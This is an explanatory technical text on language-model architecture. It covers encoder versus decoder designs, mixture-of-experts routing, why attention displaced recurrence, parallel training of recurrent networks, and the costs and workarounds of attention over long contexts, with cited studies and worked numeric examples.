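BERT has only an encoder, in which every position can use the words on both sides of it. This rules out ordinary next-token prediction, because the input would already contain the answer. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead selected 15 percent of the tokens, replaced most of these with a mask symbol and trained the network to restore the originals. The smaller BERT model was the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model and almost identical in design except for the attention mask. It averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT. But BERT is poorly suited to writing, since it produces one output for each token it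 receives and was not trained to continue a text.

GPT models are decoder-only, which means that they have a causal mask and generate text. The name is slightly misleading because they have no encoder whose output they could decode. The same layers process the question and the answer as a single sequence.

This simplicity helped make decoder-only models standard. Any task that can be written as text can be given to the model as text to continue, without a separate network for the input. The model also learns more from each text, because every token is a prediction target, compared with 15 percent of tokens in BERT. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, trained models of about 5 billion parameters (11 billion for encoder-decoders, to match the computation) on 168 billion tokens. Immediately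 after pretraining, decoder-only models did best on tasks for which they were given no examples. After further training on many tasks, the best models were instead those that had learned to fill in masked text and in which every input token could draw on the whole input.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the shift to decoder-only models mostly to the success of GPT. They trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models usually reached a lower loss for the same training compute, but after training on instructions, the encoder-decoders performed about as well and ran more efficiently. The encoder-decoders had also predicted only half as many tokens in pretraining, because the other half of the text served as input. No such comparison exists at the size of today's largest models, so the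 case for decoder-only models at that size rests partly on common practice.

Encoders remain useful for sorting and searching text. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data. An encoder with 400 million parameters was better than a decoder with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder was trained further to fill in masked words. Decoders did better on generation tasks.

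### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router selects only a few of them to process each token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the selection is separate for each token in each layer, so they are not specialists in the human sense.

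*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how routing works in Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI. The router uses the token's vector to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each expert. Suppose four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the layer uses two. The router selects the two with the highest scores and divides each score by their total, 1.4, to get weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, then adds the results to the output of a shared expert that processes every token. Because the scores affect the layer's output, gradient descent can train the router too.

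Without a correction, a few experts may get most of the tokens while the others learn little. Trinity's training program therefore adds a bias to each expert's score, raising it for neglected experts and lowering it for overused ones. With a bias of 0.4, the third expert in the example would reach 0.7 and displace the second. The bias affects only the selection, so the weights would still come from the original scores of 0.8 and 0.3. Early runs of Trinity Large had unstable routing. The researchers suspected that the biases could not settle because they always moved by a fixed amount, so they made the adjustments shrink as the loads evened out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of large Chinese models that use a simpler method in their first few layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's identity.

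A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the active parameters are a rough guide to the arithmetic for each token. Reporting only the total would overstate that arithmetic by a factor of about 30, and reporting only the active parameters would leave out most of what the model has to store. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model and Mistral Large 4 both have 49 billion active parameters, but DeepSeek's has 1.6 trillion in total and Mistral's has 1 trillion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

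*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a full parameter breakdown for a smaller model. Each of 23 layers has 128 experts of 9.98 million parameters each and a shared expert of 19.96 million, for a total of 29.8 billion across the layers. A token uses six experts and the shared one in each layer, or 1.84 billion parameters across the layers. The rest of the network brings the model's total to 31.75 billion. The active count is 3.31 billion or 3.75 billion, depending on whether the convention used excludes or includes the input embeddings.

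In small models, the active parameter count can depend more on whether the input and output tables are included than on the experts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* includes a model with 1.01 billion parameters, 302 million of them active. About 197 million of the active parameters are in the input and output tables, and looking up an input embedding takes almost no arithmetic. The paper therefore warns against treating active parameters as a measure of compute.

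### What remains of the 2017 design

Trinity Large still has token embeddings, attention with queries, keys and values, residual connections, feed-forward networks that process each position separately, and a softmax over the vocabulary. Most of the details around them have changed:

| Part | 2017 transformer | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Normalization | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
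| Feed-forward layers | One network, negative numbers set to zero | Mostly mixtures of experts, with SwiGLU |
| Word order | Sines and cosines added to embeddings | Rotary encoding in three of every four layers, none in the fourth |
| Reach of self-attention | All positions the mask allows | Only nearby tokens in three of every four layers |

RMSNorm divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, skipping the step of first subtracting their average. SwiGLU expands the vector twice and multiplies the two results entry by entry, so one acts as a gate on the other. Feed-forward networks that use SwiGLU therefore have three tables, two to expand the vector and one to shrink the result back to the original size.

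Some recent models change the residual connections. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single running vector with several parallel ones, which the network mixes between layers. Unrestricted mixing often made training unstable, so the developers require the mixing weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1 in every row and column, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal. Kimi K3 weights the contributions of earlier layers selectively instead of adding them all equally, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

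Some recent models also use full attention in only some of their layers. Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of its 93 layers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The other 69 compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, as a recurrent network does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the same method in another model, which has three such layers for each one with full attention. For each token, the layer retrieves what the state holds under the token's key, compares it with the new value and stores the difference. Most layers in these models therefore use recurrence, which the 2017 design removed, while the remaining layers can still look up any earlier token directly.

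## Why attention made very large bodies of text usable for training

The 2017 design dropped recurrence mainly to make training faster. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A recurrent network has to process a text one token after another, even in training.
2. Graphics processors, the chips that do most of the training, are efficient only when they can perform large multiplications all at once.
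3. Attention can process every position of a known text at the same time.
4. Attention connects any two positions in one step, which should make links between distant words easier to learn.

The claim about distant links has the weakest evidence.

### One token at a time, or all at once

A recurrent network processes a text of 2,048 tokens in 2,048 steps, one after another. It can process many texts side by side, as developers of LSTMs routinely had it do. But training must keep every text's states in memory for backpropagation, so fewer texts fit together when they are longer, as Vaswani and colleagues noted. Adding texts to a batch also helps less and less after a point. Kaplan and colleagues put the ideal batch for their largest models at 1 to 2 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

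A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that the GPU model they used could perform 9.5 trillion operations per second. At that speed, multiplying one vector of 512 numbers by a 512-by-512 table takes about 0.06 microseconds. Fetching the table's 262,144 numbers from memory takes many times longer, and the arithmetic units are idle in the meantime. If the program multiplies 50 vectors by the same table in one operation, it fetches the table only once.

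A transformer can process every position in a text at once during training, because the full text is already available. The query, key and value at position 40 depend on the layer below, not on the same layer's result at position 39. The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so a single pass gives a valid prediction and a loss at every position. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3 whether the text has 50 tokens or 2,000. Each training batch for the original 2017 transformers held about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 of translation. The smaller of the two main models took 0.4 seconds per batch, or about 125,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs.

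A transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because it must produce tokens one at a time, as a recurrent network does.

### Costs, steps and path lengths

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types on three measures: the amount of arithmetic, the number of steps that must happen in order, and the longest path a signal must travel between two tokens. The number of tokens is n, and the length of their vectors is d. A convolutional layer computes each position from k neighboring tokens, and restricted self-attention covers only r neighbors. The values below are for n = 50 and d = 512, with k = 3 and r = 10 as examples.

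| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps in order | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d = 1.3 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | nd² = 13.1 million | n = 50 | n = 50 |
| Convolutional | knd² = 39.3 million | 1 | logₖ n ≈ 4 |
| Restricted self-attention | rnd = 0.26 million | 1 | n/r = 5 |

The formulas show how computation grows but omit constant factors, so their values allow only rough comparisons. Self-attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries. With 512-entry vectors, the two need the same amount at 512 tokens, and self-attention needs four times as much as recurrence at 2,048 tokens.

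The table also leaves out most of what a transformer layer does. Its figure for self-attention covers the scores and weighted averages, but the layer must also compute the queries, keys and values, combine the heads and run the feed-forward network. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, this other work takes 24d² FLOPs per token, where d is the layer's width, or 6.3 million at a width of 512. The scores and averages take about 51,000 in a text of 50 tokens, less than 1 percent of the total. An LSTM layer of the same width has eight matrices of d² parameters each and needs about 4.2 million FLOPs per token. A complete transformer layer therefore does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer, not a tenth as much as the table suggests, and it is faster because it does the arithmetic simultaneously.

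### Are distant links easier to learn?

In an LSTM, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 49 updates before it reaches the last word. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make relationships between distant words easier to learn, but they did not test this separately.

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, tested how well models handle links between distant words in English-to-German translation. German verbs must agree with their subjects, so the test set paired 35,105 correct translations with copies in which the verb had the wrong number, such as the plural "werden" for the singular "wird". A model passed if it gave the correct version a higher probability. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer passed 97.1 percent of the time and two LSTM models 95.1 and 96.3 percent. At distances of 13 words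 or more, the better LSTM model matched or beat the transformer. A convolutional network, which also has shorter paths between distant words than an LSTM, passed only 84.9 percent of the time.

Tang and colleagues found no evidence for the path-length argument. The transformer produced better translations overall, scoring 26.7 BLEU against 23.3 and 24.7 for the LSTMs, and it was clearly better at choosing the right meaning of ambiguous words. They suggested that its strength was extracting meaning from context.

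However, the test covers only part of the question, because the LSTM models had attention to the source sentence and could refer back to the subject when they reached the verb. The distances were also short for a network that can retain information for several hundred steps. Path length could still matter over thousands of tokens, where a fixed-size state must store much more.

### The translation results of 2017

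Vaswani and colleagues trained their translation models on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The big model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, 2 points above the best earlier result. The smaller base model trained in 12 hours. The table compares both models with three earlier systems and with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, and lists training compute in FLOPs.

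| Model | German BLEU | German cost | French BLEU | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
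| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model's result for German is the most striking, since it beat every earlier system at a third of the cost of the cheapest. The big model was no cheaper than GNMT for German and cost more than twice as much as ConvS2S. For French it cost a fifth to a sixth as much as the single models it beat, while the base model scored below all of them. (The paper's text gives the big model's French score as 41.0, not 41.8.)

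Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOPs in the table by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, rather than by counting the arithmetic the models did. For the big model, 3.5 days on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The estimate for a network that leaves its processors idle half the time is therefore twice the arithmetic it did. The base model has 65 million parameters and processed about 5 billion tokens in training. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token gives at most 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, well below the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ in the table.

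### Fewer hours, or a lower loss for the same arithmetic

The 2017 figures combine the claim that a transformer finishes the same amount of arithmetic sooner with the claim that it learns more from each operation, and so would reach a lower loss even if both networks ran equally fast.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google translation model that combined an LSTM with techniques from the transformer, including several attention heads and layer normalization. On English to German it scored 28.49 BLEU, against 27.94 for the big transformer under the same scoring rules. On English to French the scores were 41.00 and 40.73. Google's older LSTM system had scored 24.67 on English to German, so recurrence was evidently not the main cause of the older system's low score.

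The LSTM model needed 10 percent less arithmetic per sentence pair than the transformer (28.1 billion FLOPs against 31.2 billion for a forward pass, assuming 50 tokens in each sentence), but each GPU processed only 30 pairs a second with the LSTM, compared with 50 with the transformer. Chen and colleagues made up for this by training the LSTM on 32 GPUs instead of 16. Training for German took 40 hours with the LSTM and 48 with the transformer, or 1,280 GPU-hours against 768. These were single sentences, and processing tokens in order slows training more as the text gets longer.

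There is also evidence that transformers make better use of computation in language modeling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed 231 published models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various inventions to find out which were responsible. Most made little difference, and the largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

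Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network on web text at a range of sizes and counted the FLOPs with a profiler, so idle hardware did not affect the comparison. They fitted a curve of this form to the best loss L at each amount of compute C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

An estimated 1.9 nats of the loss come from uncertainty that no model can remove. The rest of the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent α of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute reduces this part by 19 percent in a transformer and 14 percent in an LSTM.

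Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the change in architecture. The transformer in this comparison included later improvements such as rotary encoding, but a version with older parts had nearly the same exponent, 0.089, so the steeper slope seems to come from the basic design.

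The experiments were small, with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of at most 20.5 million. A loss of 4.4 nats is a perplexity of about 81, which is poor for a language model. The texts were 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's training passed gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time. The LSTM had a single layer, although Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at these sizes. They also acknowledged that researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and that better settings might narrow the gap. Small errors in the exponents can greatly change an extrapolation. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent either way, their central estimate of 3,360 times total progress up to 2023 became as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

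The translation experiment and this one do not necessarily conflict. Chen and colleagues' LSTM had attention to the source sentence, while Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had to store all its information about the text in a fixed-size state. The improvement in loss may come more from access to earlier tokens than from removing recurrence.

### Training recurrent networks in parallel

If speed was the LSTM's main handicap, faster training should make it competitive. In *ParaRNN*, a study from Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a faster way to train adapted versions of the LSTM and of the GRU, a simpler gated network.

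Their method builds on how easily linear recurrences can be computed in parallel. Suppose each new state is half the old one plus 1. Two steps then give a quarter of the old state plus 1.5, whatever the old state was, so a program can merge the two steps before the old state has been computed. It can then merge pairs of merged steps, and so on, which takes 11 rounds for 2,048 tokens because 2¹¹ is 2,048. This procedure is called a parallel scan, and linear recurrent networks such as Mamba rely on it. The steps of an LSTM don't merge in this way because each one contains nonlinear functions.

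Danieli and colleagues got around this with Newton's method, which solves difficult equations by repeated correction:

1. The program guesses all the states of a text at once. It computes each from the current token alone, as if the previous state were zero.
2. It checks how far each guess is from what the network would compute from the guess before it.
3. It replaces the network's step at each position with a linear approximation, which is accurate near the guess.
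4. It solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, corrects all the states and returns to the second step.

Three repetitions were enough in these networks, though in theory the process can take as many as there are tokens, which would save nothing. With three, 2,048 tokens take 33 rounds of merging instead of 2,048 steps. The recurrent part of the network ran up to 665 times faster than it did step by step.

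The method needed a simplification. In a standard LSTM, every entry of the hidden state can influence every other entry at the next step, and merging steps of that kind would be far too expensive. Danieli and colleagues removed these connections within the recurrent layer and left the mixing of entries to the feed-forward layers. They built the rest of the network much like a transformer, with recurrent layers in place of attention, and trained it at four sizes. The perplexities were:

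| Parameters | Transformer | Adapted LSTM | Adapted GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 |

The largest models trained on 138 billion tokens. A training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the GRU and 715 for the LSTM, so the recurrent networks were slower but no longer impractical. Mamba2, a linear recurrent network, had the lowest perplexity (8.62) at 7 billion parameters.

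Attention was therefore not strictly necessary for parallel training or for reaching this perplexity. In the table, the transformer's lead shrinks with size and then disappears, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found. Their single-layer LSTM was fairly representative of the years before 2017, but its shallow slope may not hold for recurrent networks in general. However, Danieli and colleagues trained all their models on texts of 2,048 tokens, and average perplexity on such texts is a poor measure of how well a network can retrieve a detail from far back.

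The result also came eight years after the transformer. In 2017, developers who wanted to process all positions at once could choose between convolution and attention, and attention gave better translations. Newton's method still does not solve the problem for every recurrent network. *ParaRNN* depends on the simplified connections and on quick convergence. Its developers say users must check for quick convergence in each new design. According to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), nonlinear recurrent networks in general still have to process text token by token in pretraining.

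### What parallel training gives up

Some problems seem to require many steps, each depending on the result of the last. A recurrent network performs at least one such step per token, so a longer text requires a longer chain of steps. In a transformer, the number of layers determines the length of the chain in a single pass, however long the text is, and the extra work for additional tokens can be done in parallel.

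Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of constant depth can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This assumption is generous, because real models have fixed precision. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. The class of problems they can solve, called TC⁰, probably excludes some that ordinary programs solve easily, such as large systems of linear equations, although nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as easy to parallelize as the transformer would have similar limits. They also raised the possibility that the restriction helps learning by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions, but said they had no evidence for this.

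The theorem concerns exact answers to problems of unlimited size, so a transformer may still solve every case that comes up in practice. It also covers only a single pass through the layers. Each new token brings another pass, so a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can recover some sequential computation, but it answers more slowly.

Danieli and colleagues trained single-layer networks to decide whether a sequence of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network can do this with one bit of memory that flips at every 1, and the adapted LSTM and GRU were right every time. The transformer layer scored 53 percent and Mamba2 about the same, barely better than guessing. Circuits in TC⁰ can solve this problem, so the low scores reflect a failure of learning in a very small model.

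*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, a task that is probably outside TC⁰. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well. The paper also estimates how much this ability slows computation. For texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, a transformer needs a depth proportional to 16 to 20 when each gate has a limited number of inputs. Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need a depth proportional to 256 to 400, even with unlimited parallel hardware and numbers of limited precision. Linear recurrent networks need a depth much closer to a transformer's, and some kinds can solve problems that transformers probably cannot.

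These estimates cast some doubt on how much sequential computation the *ParaRNN* models do. If three corrections are enough to find all the states of a text, the result does not depend on a long chain of steps, each needing the output of the one before. The networks could in principle use such chains, but the ones that trained quickly in parallel seem to use them little on ordinary text.

Some developers accept slower training in part of the network instead. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a nonlinear recurrent layer, which *ParaTTT* (2026) notes must still process tokens in order. In a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that also used attention, these layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with linear recurrent layers. Replacing just one recurrent layer with a nonlinear one in an existing model of this kind improved accuracy by a similar amount and hardly slowed training.

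## The cost of attention on long texts, and the designs that reduce it

GPT-3 had a context length of 2,048 tokens, the most text it could take into account at once. MiniMax M4, a Chinese model from December 2026, has a context length of one million tokens, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). At that length, a model built like GPT-3 would use most of its arithmetic for attention and need terabytes of memory for a single text. Newer designs avoid this in several ways, but nearly all of them lose some of attention's direct access to every earlier token.

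### When the square of the length matters

In full attention, each head compares every pair of positions, so a text of n tokens needs n² scores. That is a million scores for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. The causal mask makes almost half of them unnecessary, but doubling the length of the text still roughly quadruples the number.

The work in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to n, the number of tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the attention scores and weighted averages take 2 × n × d FLOPs per token in each layer of width d, and everything else takes 24d². The two are equal when n is 12 times d, which is about 147,000 tokens for GPT-3, with its width of 12,288. At 2,048 tokens, the scores and averages add only 1.4 percent to GPT-3's arithmetic, but at a million they would take almost seven times as much as everything else in the layers. For the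 smallest GPT-3 model, with a width of 768, the two are equal at about 9,200 tokens.

A better algorithm probably can't remove the n² without changing the result. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that self-attention needs roughly n² time in the worst case if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that no algorithm for satisfiability, a basic logic problem, is much faster than trying every combination. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two related hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by the AI model Claude, but their method does not speed up satisfiability, so the bound for attention still stands. The 2022 paper also shows that linear time is possible if a polynomial replaces the exponential function in the scores.

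### The key-value cache

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic, because the key-value cache grows with every token. In a model shaped like GPT-3, each of the 96 layers stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers per token, counting all heads together. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, one token needs

2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

The cache for a text of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 gigabytes. A million tokens take 4.7 terabytes, about 13 times as much as the model's parameters. An Nvidia A100, a common GPU of the early 2020s, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache for a million tokens would need 59 of them.

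The model also has to read the cache again for every new token. A program that serves many users can read the parameters once and apply them to all users' texts, but it has to read a separate cache for each text. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at a million tokens, reading the caches takes more than 94 percent of the time per token in current full-attention models that serve many texts at once. The recent large model Qwen-3.5-397B needs only 15 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, about 1/300 of what the GPT-3 design would need. It stores the cache as 8-bit numbers and uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers.

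### FlashAttention: the same result with less memory traffic

A GPU has a large main memory and a small, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. On the A100, the small memory holds 192 kilobytes per processor and is roughly ten times as fast as main memory. Standard attention programs write the full n × n table of scores to main memory, read it back for the softmax, write the resulting weights, and read those back to average the values. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided storing the table.

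Their program loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, processes it and moves on to the next. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over all scores, which the program doesn't know until the last block. It therefore keeps a running total and corrects the average as it goes. In the earlier example of "the cat slept", the exponentials of the three scores for "slept" were 2.03, 16.92 and 8.34. If the first block contains "the" and "cat", the running total is 18.95 and the average of their values is (1.07, 8.93). The next block adds "slept", with the value (10, 10):

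(18.95 × (1.07, 8.93) + 8.34 × (10, 10)) / 27.29 ≈ (3.8, 9.3)

FlashAttention produces the same output as standard attention. During training, it recomputes the attention scores in backpropagation instead of storing them. In a test on GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOPs but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

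FlashAttention computes attention exactly, and its working memory grows with n instead of n². But the arithmetic and memory traffic still grow with n², according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), and the key-value cache is as large as before. The program also has to be rewritten for new hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, multiplication is now so fast that the exponentials in the softmax have become a bottleneck, so FlashAttention's fourth version approximates them with polynomials, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

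### Shared and compressed keys and values

Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. If the 96 heads in each GPT-3 layer shared eight sets, the cache for a million tokens would take 393 gigabytes instead of 4.7 terabytes. Each head still has its own queries, so heads in a group can weight the text differently. Sirovatka and colleagues, who used this method in Trinity Large, write that it roughly matches the quality of separate keys and values. The method doesn't reduce the arithmetic for attention scores, because every head still computes its own.

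Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token in each layer. Trained tables of parameters expand this vector into different keys and values for every head. If the GPT-3 design stored 1,024 numbers this way instead of 24,576, its cache would be 24 times smaller. The drawback is that all the information the heads might use from a token has to fit into those 1,024 numbers.

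### Local windows and sparse selection

A local window lets each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, so the number of scores grows with n × w and the cache stops growing once the window is full. GPT-3 used a local pattern in alternate layers. With Trinity Large's pattern of three local layers to one full-attention layer and a window of 4,096 tokens, the GPT-3 design would need a cache of about 1.2 terabytes for a million tokens, nearly all of it for the full-attention layers.

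A token can still receive information from outside its window indirectly, because the vectors at the window's far edge contain information from their own windows one layer down. With a window of 4,096 tokens, ten layers reach back about 41,000 tokens. But a detail from that far back has to be preserved through ten rounds of mixing with other tokens, much as it would through many updates in a recurrent network.

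Sparse selection chooses positions by content instead. Typically, the model uses short vectors to compute a rough score for every earlier position, then applies ordinary attention only to the highest-scoring positions. A relevant token that scores too low contributes nothing. The model still has to score every earlier position for each new token, so the total work remains quadratic in the length of the text, though with a much smaller constant.

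Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this scan by having models state which parts of the text they need. They divided the text into labeled chunks of about 2,000 tokens and told the model to mark whether each part of its answer required the whole text, particular chunks or only what it had written so far. On 15 tasks, this reduced the number of tokens attended to by 46 percent in Gemma-4-31B and 20 percent in Qwen-3.6-27B, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. The result is less reliable for Qwen, where the reduction ranged from 6 to 31 percent over three runs. The researchers also excluded six kinds of text from the main results because the method lost accuracy on them or did not reduce the number of tokens attended to.

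The company Subquadratic reports that its sparse-attention model SubQ Savant, which has a context length of four million tokens, uses constant computation per token. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a delay before the first token of 10.3 seconds for a million tokens and 45 seconds for four million. The delay is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas quadratic growth would make it about 16 times as long. The model scored 92.6 percent at four million tokens on RULER, a set of tests that mostly involve finding items in long texts.

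### DeepSeek-V4's two kinds of compressed attention

DeepSeek-V4 combines compression, sparse selection and local windows. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention, which *DeepSeek-V4* calls compressed sparse attention and heavily compressed attention. Both merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens into one. The larger V4 model uses these settings:

| | Compressed sparse | Heavily compressed |
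|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries for a million tokens | 250,000 | About 7,800 |
| Entries used for each new token | 1,024 | All |
| Recent tokens also kept uncompressed | 128 | 128 |

A compressed entry is a weighted average over a block of tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content and their positions in the block. In the sparse layers, each entry also draws on the previous block of four, so neighboring entries overlap. A small set of extra heads scores all 250,000 entries and selects the 1,024 highest-scoring ones, which correspond to about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4 percent of the text. The heavily compressed layers skip this selection because they have only 7,800 entries, few enough to use in full. Each entry serves as both key and value for all 128 heads.

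A token can't use a compressed entry that contains later tokens, so without the uncompressed window it couldn't access the earlier tokens in its own unfinished block.

At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. V3.2 was already an efficient design with sparse selection. V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size needed for ordinary grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values. Compressing the text accounts for only part of this reduction, since storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the cache by itself.

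Training on long texts still takes a lot of computation, so V4's training began with texts of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. The smaller model used full attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse selection when the texts reached 64,000 tokens. The design is weakest at preserving exact wording, because one vector for 128 tokens can hardly preserve all of them. To recover a precise detail from far back, the model depends on the sparse layers to select the right passage.

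### Linear attention and Mamba

Linear attention removes the softmax, which makes it possible to multiply in a different order. (QKᵀ)V requires n × n scores, but Q(KᵀV) gives the same result without them. KᵀV is a table whose size depends only on the length of the keys and values, and the model can update it one token at a time:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Here S is the state, k, v and q are the token's key, value and query, and o is the output. The product kvᵀ is a table of every entry of the key times every entry of the value. The three tables from the keys and values of "the cat slept" add up to a table with rows (20, 10) and (10, 30). The query of "slept", (1, 2), gives 1 × (20, 10) + 2 × (10, 30) = (40, 70). Weighting the three values directly by their dot products of 1, 4 and 3 also gives (40, 70). In this version "cat" has half of the total weight, compared with 62 percent under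 softmax, because the exponential in softmax gives more weight to the best match.

The state in this example has four numbers, however long the text gets. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a typical size of 128 × 128 numbers per head in current models, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens contain. With a state of this size in every head, the GPT-3 design would need 0.3 gigabytes for a text of any length.

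Linear attention is therefore a recurrent network. *Mamba*, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, arrived at a similar design from state-space models, which describe a system by a state that changes according to a linear equation. Earlier state-space models applied the same equation at every step, while Mamba computes parts of it from the current token, so it can retain some tokens and ignore others. In its second version, as *SinkState* (2026) describes it, the update is the one above with a decay factor α between 0 and 1:

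Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

The factor serves the same purpose as the LSTM's forget gate, but it doesn't depend on the layer's previous state. The steps therefore stay linear, and a parallel scan can combine them during training.

### How well fixed-size states recall details

Linear recurrent networks are competitive with transformers on average loss. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and their linear recurrent network did better than a transformer. But these networks have a specific weakness that doesn't show up in an average over all tokens.

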